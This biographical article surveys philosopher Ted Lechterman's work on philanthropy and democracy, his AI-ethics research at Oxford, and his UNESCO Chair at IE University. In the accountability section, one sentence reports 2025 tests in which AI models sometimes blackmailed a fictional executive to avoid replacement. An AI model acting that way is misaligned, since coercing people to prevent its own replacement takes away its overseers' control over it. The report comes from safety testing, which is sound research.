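# Ted Lechterman: from political theory at Princeton to AI ethics at IE University

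## Princeton, Stanford and the study of philanthropy

Theodore "Ted" Lechterman is a political philosopher who studies how democratic ideals apply to people and organisations outside government. He is Associate Professor of Philosophy at IE University in Spain, where he holds a UNESCO Chair in AI Ethics and Governance, a research and teaching programme run by the university under an agreement with UNESCO. Until he took up artificial intelligence in 2020, his main subject was philanthropy, the giving of private money for public purposes. It was the subject of his doctoral thesis at Princeton and his book *The Tyranny of Generosity*, published by Oxford University Press.

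A staff profile, IE University's *Theodore Lechterman*, gives these dates:

- 2008: A.B. in Government, Harvard University
- 2013: M.A. in Politics, Princeton University
- 2016: Ph.D. in Politics, Princeton University
- 2016–2018: Interdisciplinary Ethics Postdoctoral Fellow, Stanford University
- 2018–2019: Justitia Amplificata Postdoctoral Fellow, Goethe University Frankfurt
- 2019–2020: Thyssen Postdoctoral Fellow, Hertie School, Berlin
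- 2020–2022: Research Fellow in Ethics in AI, University of Oxford
- 2022–present: IE University, as assistant professor until 2026 and associate professor since

Between Harvard and Princeton he worked for Corporate Accountability International, a group that campaigns against abuses by large companies, and then for the Social Science Research Council in New York.

### From thesis to book

At Princeton, Lechterman studied political theory, the part of political science concerned with how societies ought to organise and justify power. His thesis was titled "Donors' Democracy: Private Philanthropy and Political Morality", and he kept that title when he began to turn it into a book. His outline of the book appears on his fellow's page, *Theodore M. Lechterman*, at the Forschungskolleg Humanwissenschaften, an institute for advanced study near Frankfurt. In it he describes philanthropy as private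 power, through which donors who hold no public office can settle matters that affect everyone. He planned to examine six topics, each of which became a chapter: state support for giving, donations for political speech, how long a donor's wishes should bind, who should provide public goods, corporate philanthropy, and the ethics of individual giving.

The project's starting point reflects Lechterman's training. He works in the liberal egalitarian tradition, whose central modern figure is John Rawls, and begins by asking what role philanthropy should play in a democracy that functions more or less well. That tradition had paid little attention to giving. Emma Saunders-Hastings, in *Critical Dialogue* (2023), an exchange of book reviews with Lechterman, notes that liberal egalitarians usually treated donations as a poor substitute for what the state owes people, or as a way to fund whatever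 the state may not. Lechterman gave donations the kind of scrutiny that political theorists normally give courts and legislatures.

From September 2016, Lechterman held a joint fellowship at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society and its McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. He worked there with Rob Reich, a political theorist who examines whether philanthropy serves democracy in his book *Just Giving* (2018). The two wrote a chapter on political theory for the third edition of *The Nonprofit Sector: A Research Handbook*, and Lechterman developed *The Tyranny of Generosity* under Reich's direction.

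Lechterman then spent a year in Frankfurt at the invitation of the political philosopher Rainer Forst and the research group Justitia Amplificata, while still completing the book. A year at the Hertie School followed.

Sources date *The Tyranny of Generosity* to either 2021 or 2022 because, according to Texas A&M University's catalogue, Oxford University Press published the book in print in 2021 and the electronic edition is dated 2022.

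### Giving as power

Philosophers who write about charity mostly discuss the donor's choice of whether to give, how much, and to whom. In *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, an essay that introduced the book on the blog HistPhil, Lechterman starts with the institutions that give donors that choice. Laws on property, contracts and organisations help to determine who has money to give away. Governments decide which tasks to leave to donors, and the list changes over time. In classical Athens donations often paid for military campaigns, an arrangement hardly any theorist would defend today. Governments also reward some kinds of gift and discourage others. Even with kind motives, a donor who opens a school or endows a think tank is therefore using powers granted by public rules to decide a public matter.

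Lechterman thinks that philanthropy can conflict with democratic equality, the ideal that members of a society decide their common affairs together, on equal terms, because it can take decisions out of public hands. His examples are poverty relief, basic education and police protection, which people need to have the standing of free and equal citizens. He calls the principle at stake democratic sovereignty, which requires that major social outcomes come from decisions that citizens have collectively authorised. Even if a foundation ran better schools than the city does, parents would still depend for something vital on a body that they never authorised and that need not answer to them.

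Philanthropy can also turn unequal wealth into unequal political influence, even where donors have every right to be active. Michael Hartmann quotes the relevant passages of the book in his review essay *Philanthropy's Corruption of Politics, and Vice Versa* (Capital Research Center, 2024). Under what Lechterman calls official proceduralism, political equality concerns only elections and the decisions of officials. He defends a wider view, associational proceduralism, which extends the demand for equality to organisations that shape public opinion before anyone votes. He concedes that the narrower view would be compelling if civil society consisted of loose and fleeting gatherings. But professionally managed organisations now conduct most of its activity, and they respond to their funders. Capping campaign donations while leaving gifts to think tanks unlimited therefore addresses only part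 of the problem.

Still, Lechterman believes democracy needs philanthropy. Citizens disagree deeply about art, religion, sport and many other goods that markets supply badly, and a government that follows the majority will neglect what minorities value. Donations let those minorities fund their own preferences, and everyone gains from the greater variety. Donations also pay for associations in which people practise politics and contest what the government does. These groups can hardly stay independent if the government funds them.

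Some critics of tax relief for donors, among them the political theorist Chiara Cordelli, want to direct it towards charities that help the worst off. Lechterman disagrees, because he thinks society as a whole is obliged to help them. In his view, the case for subsidy is at least as strong when the money goes to "discretionary" public goods, which justice doesn't require, so an amateur orchestra might qualify more easily than a soup kitchen.

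### Tax relief and vouchers

The usual form of subsidy, a tax deduction, nevertheless troubles Lechterman. At an illustrative tax rate of 30%, a donor who gives 1,000 to a charity and deducts the gift from taxable income pays 300 less in tax. The public has in effect paid 300 of the gift, though the donor alone chose the charity. Someone who gives 100 directs 30 of public money, while someone who gives a million directs 300,000. Although both receive the same rate of relief, the subsidy increases the richer donor's lead in influence. The lead grows further where tax rates rise with income, because a gift of 1,000 costs a donor taxed at 40% only 600.

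Lechterman proposes a system of vouchers as an alternative. Every citizen of voting age would receive the same amount and could divide it among organisations, which would redeem the vouchers for cash. Those who wanted to give more could buy extra vouchers at a steadily rising price, so each further bit of influence would cost them more. Nonprofits could accept only vouchers for "expressive" work such as advocacy, so the rich could not give cash instead. If each voucher brought an organisation 100, and the first extra one cost 100, the second 200, the third 300 and so on, ten extra vouchers would cost the buyer 5,500 and bring the organisation 1,000.

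His proposals on essential goods are milder than the book's title suggests. He wants reliable public funding and public oversight, with donors stepping in temporarily and helping public bodies to take over. He does not want to outlaw private giving to relieve poverty or illness, because he thinks a ban could do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve.

Lechterman argues that redistributing wealth would not remove the need to reform giving, because most theories of justice permit some inequality of wealth, and richer people could still buy influence through donations. That seems right. A more practical weakness of the voucher scheme is that somebody must decide what counts as expressive work. A church that runs a food bank and also campaigns on abortion may use the same staff and building for both, and the official who draws the line between the two gains considerable power over civil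 society.

Other chapters apply the same ideas to particular kinds of gift. Lechterman defends limited deference to the wishes of dead donors, arguing that it makes the living engage with the wisdom of earlier generations. He also finds a democratic element in the economist Milton Friedman's argument against corporate philanthropy.

### The objection to effective altruism

The effective altruism movement urges people to give where evidence suggests their money does the most good. Lechterman (2020) criticises both the movement and the critics who tell it to take up politics instead. He developed this article, *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, at Stanford and published it in the journal *Polity*. The book's sixth chapter has the same title.

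Lechterman first sides with the critics. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, has long recommended malaria nets and deworming pills, and he argues that these relieve the symptoms of failed institutions. Paraguay eliminated malaria through government policy, and the World Health Organization certified it as free of the disease in 2018. Free services from abroad may delay such policies, because they take pressure off the state and draw skilled staff away from public agencies.

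Lechterman traces the oversight to a narrow idea of rigour. The movement's leaders favour the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers give an intervention to some people or villages, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Researchers can test bed nets this way by assigning them to villages at random, but they cannot randomly assign public health systems to countries. A donor who insists on the most certain evidence will therefore fund small, local projects, even if a riskier reform has a higher expected value, meaning the size of the possible gain multiplied by its probability. As an example of how large the gains can be, Lechterman cites China's agricultural reforms, which are credited with lifting 800 million people out of poverty since the early 1980s.

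GiveWell admitted in 2016 that it had "little sense" of how far the Against Malaria Foundation displaced government spending. Lechterman reads the admission as a failure to take the risk seriously, but the same lack of data means his own worry is unproven in that case. In the Chinese example, the government carried out the reforms itself, so their success is little evidence of what a foreign donor's money could have achieved. Lechterman also cites the philosopher Mathias Risse, who holds that the conditions for development must arise within a country.

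The moral side of the complaint doesn't depend on those estimates. A charity that controls vital supplies, and may withdraw them when the next ranking comes out, has power over the people who rely on them. Donors who fund only what meets their own standards of value also treat the recipients' judgement as inferior. Lechterman adds that people in severe poverty care about this. In a survey of 60,000 people in 50 countries, they tended to name powerlessness and humiliation as their chief concerns, ahead of physical discomfort.

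Lechterman answers the critics by arguing that effective altruists' methods for ranking aid programmes do not carry over well to political reform. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped to inspire the movement, had praised an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers, and put its return at 580% in one year. Lechterman thinks this figure leaves out most of what matters. Oxfam could win because it had spent decades building expertise and local partnerships, which donors would not have funded if they had demanded a return on each campaign. A reversal in the next budget would have wiped out the gain, while a well-publicised defeat might have strengthened the idea that a country's people own its resources. He draws on the political scientist Steven Teles, who argues that American liberal funders of the 1970s to 2000s were preoccupied with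 measurement, while conservative funders built up organisations and left them to adapt.

Money in politics again raises the problem of power. From the late 1990s, large American foundations, including Gates, Broad and Walton, promoted competition and performance-based evaluation in public schools. Surveys found that ordinary citizens were much less keen on market-style reforms than wealthy ones, but opponents had far less money. Lechterman compares using wealth in this way to shouting down an opponent at a town meeting, since both give a person an advantage without making their opinion any better.

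He suggests some partial remedies:

- Donors can run aid programmes as trials and hand successful ones to local authorities, an idea that builds on Reich's defence of foundations.
- They can help poor communities to organise and speak for themselves.
- They can limit their own advocacy to causes where they offset another powerful interest, such as tobacco companies that market in developing countries.

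Lechterman grants that nothing in effective altruism's official commitments prevents it from changing its methods, so the complaint about measurement concerns a habit the movement could drop. The complaint about influence is more fundamental, because if effective altruists became excellent political strategists, their money would have more influence and the inequality would be worse.

### Readers on the right, and Saunders-Hastings

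The book received an honourable mention for the European Consortium for Political Research's political theory prize. Lechterman's later work on philanthropy includes the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the subject (2024).

One of the warmer early responses came from the American right. Hartmann, a senior fellow at the conservative Capital Research Center, first published his essay in January 2022. He accepts much of Lechterman's diagnosis and urges conservatives and populists to engage with it. He considers establishment philanthropy inordinately rich and progressive, and argues that the tax system makes citizens who reject its politics contribute to it. He also notes that conservatives have often liked vouchers in education and welfare. But much of his objection is to the big foundations' progressive leanings, whereas Lechterman's argument applies equally to the conservative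 donors whose patience Teles admired.

*In Defense of Generosity*, a review in the classical liberal magazine *Law & Liberty*, is hostile. The reviewer objects to the book's title, since generosity in Aristotle's sense is a virtue and cannot tyrannise anyone, and compares limits on rich donors to shortening tall people because they get more than their share of top jobs. The comparison is weak because tax law pays people to give but not to be taller. The reviewer's better argument is that only a state could impose the voucher scheme, which would reduce freedom somewhat, and that nobody can foresee all the effects of rewriting customs of giving that took generations to form.

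The most searching criticism came from Saunders-Hastings, a sympathetic reader and political theorist then at Ohio State University, who had written her own book on philanthropy and democratic equality. She and Lechterman reviewed each other's books in *Perspectives on Politics* in March 2023. She doubts that his argument suits existing democracies. He defends subsidies partly as a corrective to majority rule, but she argues that in many countries rich interests have more influence than majorities. She adds that where public institutions are unresponsive, citizens may lose little democratic control when a donor steps in.

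Lechterman replies that a society shouldn't abolish a sound institution over a defect that may be temporary, just as it wouldn't abolish judicial review after a few years of overactive judges. He adds that subsidies also protect civil society from authoritarian governments, and that his steeply progressive version would reduce the inequality that worries her. He concedes more on the second point. He says that private bodies acting in place of governments can inherit democratic duties, and should offer the people affected some input and oversight for as long as the arrangement lasts.

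Saunders-Hastings also asks which goods count as essential. Schooling mixes things that justice requires with extras, so a regulator might have to rule that donors may buy new textbooks but not train teachers. Any such ruling needs a theory of what justice demands, and the book doesn't supply a full one. Lechterman makes a large concession here, agreeing that his arguments can't be applied without a worked-out account of the decent minimum. Until there is one, a legislature could use his theory to identify what to debate, but not to decide which gifts to refuse. He would judge each service by its relation to basic rights rather than bar donors from whole sectors.

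Lechterman asks Saunders-Hastings a similar question about how anyone can know which matters are of common concern, and so open to democratic control. She thinks he has the order backwards, because the public works out what is a public matter by arguing about it. She writes that the name over a gallery door might not ordinarily be a public matter, but that the name Sackler was one in 2022. (Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin.) Lechterman wants a standard that comes before the argument, because otherwise voters who have never objected to a large role for donors might seem to have approved it. Saunders-Hastings answers that the communities affected often do object, and that a national election doesn't settle the matter for them.

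In the same exchange, Lechterman extended one of Saunders-Hastings's arguments beyond philanthropy. She had argued that giving circles, whose members pool their money and choose causes together, are not democratic merely because members treat one another as equals, since the circles still exercise power over people outside them. Lechterman saw a similar confusion in calls to "democratize" artificial intelligence. He wrote that wider access to the technology and more popular input may both be worth having, but both can leave undemocratic conditions in place.

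## The move into AI ethics at Oxford

In 2020 Lechterman moved from Berlin to the University of Oxford, where he joined the Institute for Ethics in AI, a new research centre in the philosophy faculty. TORCH, the university's humanities research centre, announced the institute's first team of seven philosophers in *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University’s Institute for Ethics in AI*. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher, came from King's College London as director. Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown were associate professors, Lechterman and Carina Prunkl were postdoctoral fellows, and the other two members were doctoral students.

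Tasioulas did not want AI ethics to become a narrow specialism. He held that decisions about regulating AI belong to the democratic process, and that experts can improve the debate. Véliz wanted the institute's research to be "completely independent from the pressures of Big Tech".

In June 2019, Oxford announced a £150 million gift from Stephen Schwarzman, chairman and co-founder of the investment firm Blackstone. The gift funded the institute and a building to bring the university's humanities departments together. The Schwarzman Centre's *In conversation with Stephen Schwarzman* now puts the total at £185 million.

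When Becky Clark interviewed Lechterman for *The Man with the Rawlsian Tattoo*, he was teaching a new course on the ethics of AI and digital technology. His research in these years ranged from medical software to advertising on Facebook.

### What accountability means

The most general of these works is *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. Activists and researchers were warning of an "accountability gap" in AI, and several prominent scholars thought accountability was the key to governing it. Lechterman argues that they often meant different things by the word. Some called a system accountable if all its features could be justified to everyone concerned, while others required only that engineers could trace what it had done.

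In every version, one party owes another an account of something, and there is a standard for judging it. Lechterman takes two kinds of accountability from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Forensic accountability concerns who must answer for a past harm. A man who plays loud music at night is accountable in this way to his neighbours, although he has no contract with them. Agent accountability arises when one party delegates a task to another and monitors the work, as an employer does with an employee.

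Accountability can also be a virtue, which people and organisations have to varying degrees. Those who have it welcome scrutiny and correct their failures. This adds to the confusion, because calling a company accountable is praise, even though holding it accountable for an oil spill means blaming it.

Disputes stall when each side has a different kind of accountability in mind. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane found that the World Bank was highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect, so its defenders and critics can both be right.

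Philosophers also separate accountability from responsibility, though they disagree about how. On one view, a person can be responsible without being fully accountable. Someone who commits a crime after years of psychological abuse, for example, may be responsible for it, but full blame would be unfair. Writers on computing often argue the reverse, that accountability is possible without responsibility. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders argue that an AI system cannot be responsible for wrongdoing, because it lacks the relevant intentions, but can be accountable, because people can modify or delete it. Helen Nissenbaum holds that people can be accountable for what their subordinates, pets or machines do, even when they are not responsible for it.

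An invented case shows why the distinctions matter. A city's welfare office buys a program that scores housing-benefit claims for fraud risk. One claimant gets a high score, and a caseworker stops her payments.

| Who answers | To whom | For what | By which standard | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | Welfare office | The program's error rate | The contract | Repairs, a penalty or loss of the contract |
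| Caseworker | Manager | Checking the score before acting on it | Office procedure | Retraining or discipline |
| Welfare office | Claimant | Stopping her payments | Benefits law and basic fairness | An explanation, restored payments and arrears |

The company and the caseworker have agent accountability, while the office has forensic accountability to the claimant. Suppose the contract lets the program wrongly flag up to 5% of honest claims. If the office receives 10,000 honest claims a year, the company can meet its contract while 500 people are falsely suspected. Better reporting by the company to the office would not give any of those people an appeal.

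### Gaps and remedies

Lechterman argues that accountability requires the parties to agree on its terms and the party that owes an account to be able to give one. An accountability gap is a systemic failure of either condition. For example, a welfare office might deny that it owes a claimant an explanation, or it might accept the duty but be unable to say why her score was high.

AI makes such failures more likely partly because many people and machines contribute to a result. One firm may collect the data, another build the model and a third adapt it, and nobody may have recorded who did what. The systems are also hard to understand, and companies keep some of their methods secret. In 2016 a civil society organisation revealed that American judges were using a biased sentencing tool whose criteria they did not understand.

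Even with better records and clearer software, people would still disagree about the standards themselves. If fraud investigators have always concentrated on poor districts, a program that learns from their files may do the same. People disagree about whether the program must only avoid making that inequality worse or should counteract it. By 2019 one researcher had counted 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, and Lechterman warns that having so many lets firms pick the standard that burdens them least.

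He is sceptical of the broadest remedies. A ban on AI throughout medicine or defence would stop low-risk uses along with dangerous ones, and a country that gave up military AI might be exposed to a rival that had not. A single set of rules for all AI would cover programs that compose music as well as those that help to sentence criminals. Publishing code can explain little. After Reddit released its content moderation code, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to read it. He also does not want engineers to settle ethical questions alone, because they may build their own values into the software.

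Lechterman prefers rules that vary with the stakes, the degree of human oversight and whether people can avoid the system. Developers can keep thorough records and publish assessments of likely harms. Engineers can learn to flag ethical problems, which others, including the people affected, then help resolve.

Some of the chapter is now dated. Lechterman wrote that governments had passed little legislation on AI, but the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act ties duties to how people use a system, much as he recommended, and classifies programs that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. He also considered the prospect of AI putting its own survival before human interests "somewhat remote". In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid replacement.

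His conclusion does not depend on the technology. Accountability is mainly a way to check whether people have complied with principles, and it cannot supply those principles. Officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are, in many respects, highly accountable. Unlike some theorists, who call accountability the essence of democracy, Lechterman considers it only one part, because citizens should also have an equal say in decisions before officials answer for them.

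Even so, he thinks accounts are useful before people agree on standards. They can expose violations of basic rights, which nobody can reasonably defend, and provide evidence for arguments about matters still in dispute. If the welfare office kept proper records, an auditor could find that the program flagged one district twice as often as another, and the council could then debate whether that was fair.

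### Black-box algorithms in medicine

A black-box algorithm is one whose inner workings no person can follow, such as a program that has learned to recognise skin cancer from thousands of labelled images. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that doctors can still be justified in believing such an algorithm's results.

The usual remedy for opacity is a second program that interprets the first, perhaps by marking the parts of an image that influenced the diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma object that the interpreter is opaque too, so doctors would need a further reason to trust it. Their own position, which they call computational reliabilism, is that doctors have good reason to believe a result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. To show that a process is reliable, developers can compare its results with known solutions and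 experimental data, and test whether a result is only a quirk of the model. A history of successful use and the judgement of experts also count as evidence.

They do not claim that a reliable result determines what a doctor should do. If an algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both can say they are putting safety first.

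Four members of the Oxford institute replied in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* as equal contributors: Véliz, Prunkl, Phillips-Brown and Lechterman. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of the argument compelling but give several reasons for continued fear:

- Doctors may trust software too readily, however good the case for its reliability. Being able to retrace a recommendation might offer some protection.
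- A diagnosis can contain a hidden judgement about what counts as a healthy or normal body. An algorithm that recommends chemotherapy may likewise assume that a longer life is worth more pain, and a patient who cannot discover the assumption cannot properly consent to it.
- Reliability can expire. Suppose an algorithm learns that patients who live near a toxic factory tend to have severe cancers. If the factory closes, it may go on overdiagnosing people from that area.

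Durán and Jongsma had anticipated the worry about consent. They blamed the lack of choice rather than the software's opacity, and suggested that the software offer a ranking of suitable treatments. But a ranking by months of survival hides the same judgement unless patients know how the software produced the ranking.

The factory example is harder to answer. Regular testing would catch some errors, but after a surgeon removes a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would ever have caused harm. Véliz and colleagues therefore say that only randomised controlled trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment.

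In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend their position as flexible, saying that others can add further signs of reliability to it. They agree that how much weight doctors should give these systems is an open question. They want doctors to understand the input data and watch for decline in their own skills. They do not address the factory example.

The exchange mostly concerned software for particular medical tasks. By 2026, people were also asking general-purpose chatbots medical questions. These chatbots explain their answers in fluent prose, but the explanations may not match the process that produced the answers, so the problem of opacity remains.

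### Fighting disinformation

With Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, Lechterman wrote about the governments, companies and charities that were starting to use AI against disinformation. Their paper *Combating disinformation with AI* (2021) follows such a campaign from its definition of disinformation to the action it takes.

Lange and Lechterman compare three definitions of disinformation. The first covers misleading information that someone intends to cause harm, but outsiders can rarely establish intent. The second covers misleading information that harms one party, or risks harming it, for another's benefit. This is easier to measure but may miss a malicious campaign that fails. The third is a hybrid that requires either harmful intent or systematic harm, or the risk of such harm. They consider the hybrid the soundest definition, though the most demanding to apply. It also removes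 a common distinction between disinformation and honest error, since a parent who shares dangerous medical advice in good faith would be spreading disinformation. They accept the harm-based definition for a campaign that only corrects the record, but anyone who wants to punish those responsible generally needs evidence of intent.

The next problem is classification. The tools of 2021 could look for manipulative language, automated accounts and odd physical details in faked videos, but none assessed harm. A false positive can expose an innocent person to sanctions, while a false negative lets a harmful falsehood spread. Language software may also treat one community's way of speaking as the norm and misjudge others. What experts accept as fact can also change during a pandemic. Many experts rejected face masks at first and later reversed their advice.

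Countermeasures can themselves do harm. Facebook attached a link to official information to every post that mentioned vaccines, which cast doubt even on accurate posts. Warnings aimed at particular groups may seem condescending, and covert persuasion bypasses people's reason. Exposing or hacking suspected propagators carries the greatest risks, including harming the wrong person or a suspect's family. Lange and Lechterman judge such tactics by principles from just war theory that require combatants to identify targets correctly and keep harm proportionate.

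They also ask who has the authority to act. A private group that punishes suspects risks vigilantism, though a platform's owner may enforce its terms of service. Governments have a stronger duty to tolerate misleading speech, because they can use force and because free speech helps citizens hold them to account.

The paper identifies these risks but does not explain how to balance them. Generative AI has since made convincing fakes cheap to produce in bulk, and Mamak (2026), in *Disinformation and Superspreaders*, still finds no satisfactory set of solutions.

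### The advertising boycott of Facebook

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook and other social media. Many were responding to #StopHateForProfit, a campaign by the Anti-Defamation League and other civil society groups for stronger action against hateful and false content. In *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*, Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser ask whether the companies were right to join. The article appeared in 2023, after Lechterman had moved to Spain. The three disclose that they work as contractors for Compass Ethics, a consultancy that has advised organisations on social media advertising.

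Lechterman and colleagues think boycotts have a place in democracy, though they accept much of the philosopher Waheed Hussain's case against them. Hussain challenged the common view that customers may shop where they like. He objected that a boycott turns unequal buying power into political power and replaces argument with economic pressure. Lechterman and colleagues again borrow from just war theory, asking that a boycott have a morally important cause, a plausible route to success, limited harm and reasonable public demands, and that gentler methods have failed.

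Corporations must meet a higher standard. They have far more money than citizens do, and their executives can take political positions without consulting employees or shareholders. A large employer can also threaten to leave a town that votes the wrong way, or present an attack on a competitor as a moral campaign. For companies, Lechterman and colleagues therefore tighten three of the conditions:

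- The cause must be of critical moral importance, such as widespread violations of human rights.
- The chance of success must be high.
- Companies must minimise harm to bystanders and be ready to compensate them if it is serious.

A boycott that meets all the conditions may even be a duty. They think most people would regard companies' withdrawal from apartheid South Africa as morally required, which counts against Milton Friedman's view that a company's main responsibility is to maximise profits. American advertisers who boycotted raunchy sitcoms and radio "shock jocks", by contrast, lacked a grave enough cause.

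In their view, the Facebook boycott easily passes the test of cause because people had used the platform to incite genocide. They also cite a finding that 42% of its daily users had experienced harassment there, though the figure comes from the Anti-Defamation League, which led the campaign. The boycott's prospects of success were weaker. It was due to last only a month, and most of Facebook's advertising revenue came from small businesses, so the loss barely affected its income. The chances were better if the aim was to attract public attention and prompt regulators to act, and the authors call the test of success inconclusive.

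They conclude that the boycott was "at most" permissible, and not a duty, because democratic ways of holding Facebook to account were still available. In their assessment, the low revenue loss made the boycott unlikely to hurt bystanders, but also unlikely to force Facebook to change. If organisers can count publicity as success, almost any boycott by famous brands will pass the second test, and the test will then do little to restrain corporate power.

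Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since moved further from the campaign's demands. In January 2025 it announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States, and it loosened its rules on hateful speech.

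## Posts at IE University and the UNESCO Chair

Lechterman joined IE University, a private university with campuses in Madrid and Segovia, as assistant professor of philosophy in 2022. He became associate professor in 2026, though many of the university's older web pages list him as assistant professor. Since 2024 he has also held the UNESCO Chair in AI Ethics and Governance, which the university runs from its School of Humanities.

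### How a UNESCO Chair works

UNESCO (2022) defines a UNESCO Chair in its programme guidelines as a team, led by a university or research institution, that works with UNESCO on a project in an area of common priority. The head of the university and UNESCO's Director-General sign an agreement, and an academic called the chairholder leads the team. Unlike an endowed professorship, in which income from a donor's invested gift pays a professor, a UNESCO Chair comes with no endowment. The university must already have funding or a concrete plan to raise it. It can apply for a grant from a separate UNESCO scheme, but the Chair doesn't entitle it to one.

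A university that hosts a UNESCO Chair gains UNESCO's name and contacts. To host one, it needs the endorsement of its country's National Commission for UNESCO and must then pass UNESCO's evaluation. The programme began in 1992 and has linked over 1,000 Chairs in more than 120 countries, according to UNESCO's *Placing Ethics at the Center* (2024), a news release about the Chair at IE.

IE has not published the Chair's term, budget or full staff list. Earlier UNESCO guidelines (2018) set a new Chair's term at four years, and UNESCO's application form (2022) still asked for a four-year workplan and budget. On that pattern, Lechterman's Chair would come up for renewal in 2028. The people IE has named alongside him include Antonio Aloisi, a senior fellow, and Iliana Grosse-Buening, a social entrepreneur affiliated with the Chair.

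### The Recommendation and the launch

IE University describes the Chair's mission as promoting the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in 2021. The Recommendation is not a treaty, so each government decides how to put it into practice. UNESCO offers governments two main tools, a readiness assessment of how well prepared a country is for AI and an ethical impact assessment of the likely effects of a particular system.

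By mid-2024, 53 countries had begun or completed a readiness assessment, according to IE University's *Theodore Lechterman leads panel at UNESCO's Policy Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is a lot for a voluntary scheme, but an assessment only identifies what a country lacks. The government still has to find the money and pass the laws to address it.

IE and UNESCO formally established the Chair in March 2024 and held a public launch at IE Tower in Madrid on 28 October. Lechterman's keynote was about what he calls "ethicophobia", a reluctance among those who govern AI to talk about ethics. IE University's *IE School of Humanities hosts the launch of the UNESCO Chair* quotes him as saying that institutions prefer "vague and controversial euphemisms", such as AI safety, value alignment, responsible AI and trustworthy AI.

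The complaint is similar to his point at Oxford that accountability depends on principles that must come from elsewhere. A company may call its software trustworthy because it passed a set of tests, without defending the choice of tests.

Still, the charge fits some of these terms better than others. AI safety and value alignment also refer to technical research. Engineers trying to make a system pursue the goals its developers intended would have work to do even if everyone agreed on ethics. Lechterman has a stronger case on the question of whose goals the system should pursue, which engineering can't settle. He has also used one of the terms he criticizes, praising the Recommendation as the most widely endorsed "set of guidelines for responsible AI" when IE University announced the Chair.

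### What the Chair has done

At the launch, UNESCO listed three tasks for the Chair: conducting research, teaching AI ethics to every IE student before graduation, and cooperating with universities in the Global South. The research was to begin with four topics: work, the future of democracy, the distribution of power over AI, and "AI for good".

It is unclear how much of the research depends on the Chair. Lechterman was working on the first topic before the Chair existed. IE University's course description *Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2022) lists the ethics of "democracy-enhancing robots" among his current projects.

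The Chair's work bringing researchers together is easier to document. At UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Bangkok in June 2025, Lechterman sat on the programme committee, chaired a full-day research workshop and moderated a panel on AI in science. Aloisi presented research on how Spanish lawyers and courts use AI. IE University's *Theodore Lechterman leads discussion on AI in Scientific Research* quotes Lechterman as saying that scientists face "a jungle of competing norms" on using AI, but that the panel had found areas of convergence, which IE did not specify.

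The Chair's partners for cooperation with the Global South are the University of Pretoria in South Africa and the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. Lechterman had argued for such partnerships at an earlier UNESCO forum in Slovenia. According to IE University's *Theodore Lechterman shares his views about the future of AI governance*, he said there that exchanging people, ideas and resources could help bridge the global divide in AI governance.

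Andrés Páez, a philosopher at Los Andes, came to IE as a visiting scholar, and Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem of Pretoria gave a keynote at a conference at IE in 2025. Both are established academics who travelled to Madrid. Joint studies, or IE sending researchers and money to its partners, would be better evidence that the partners help set the agenda.

Lechterman's role in advising governments comes mainly from a separate appointment. In 2024 UNESCO appointed him to AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, a network that helps member states carry out the Recommendation. Its experts come from more than 50 countries, according to a University of Ottawa notice about another member, *Thomas Hervé Mboa Nkoudou*. They give governments tailored policy advice on request and rely mainly on UNESCO's two assessments, according to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024).

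Lechterman took part in a policy dialogue at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in June 2024 and met fellow members in Bangkok a year later to plan their support for member states. In its reports of these meetings, IE does not name any government he has advised. Such advice may be confidential, but the public record so far includes only his appointment and some planning.

The rest of the Chair's activity is mostly public discussion. In July 2024 Lechterman held a conversation with Rohit Kumar Singh, a former secretary to the Government of India, and that October he spoke at World Summit AI in Amsterdam. Grosse-Buening leads the Responsible Tech Salon, a series of talks and workshops for IE's alumni. IE University announced a public conversation for 7 May 2026 about the next decade of AI between Lechterman and Benjamin Lange, with whom he has written about disinformation (*IE Talk in Inst. Cervantes*,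 2026).

### Courses and a courtroom in virtual reality

The Chair coordinates AI ethics teaching across the university. It develops and oversees courses at every level and supervises student theses, according to IE University's *Teaching & Outreach*. The same page still describes reaching every student as an ambition.

Lechterman's course, Ethics of Emerging Technologies, covers artificial intelligence, blockchain, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Students consider each technology's possible drawbacks and who would benefit from it. They also discuss how to define values such as privacy and fairness, what to do when these conflict, and who should make and enforce the decisions. The course is meant to teach them to defend a position and to apply its methods of reasoning to questions outside technology.

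In March 2024 he also gave an online session for IE University's *AI Ethics Challenge*, in which secondary school students competed for a scholarship by playing the chief ethics officer of an invented AI company.

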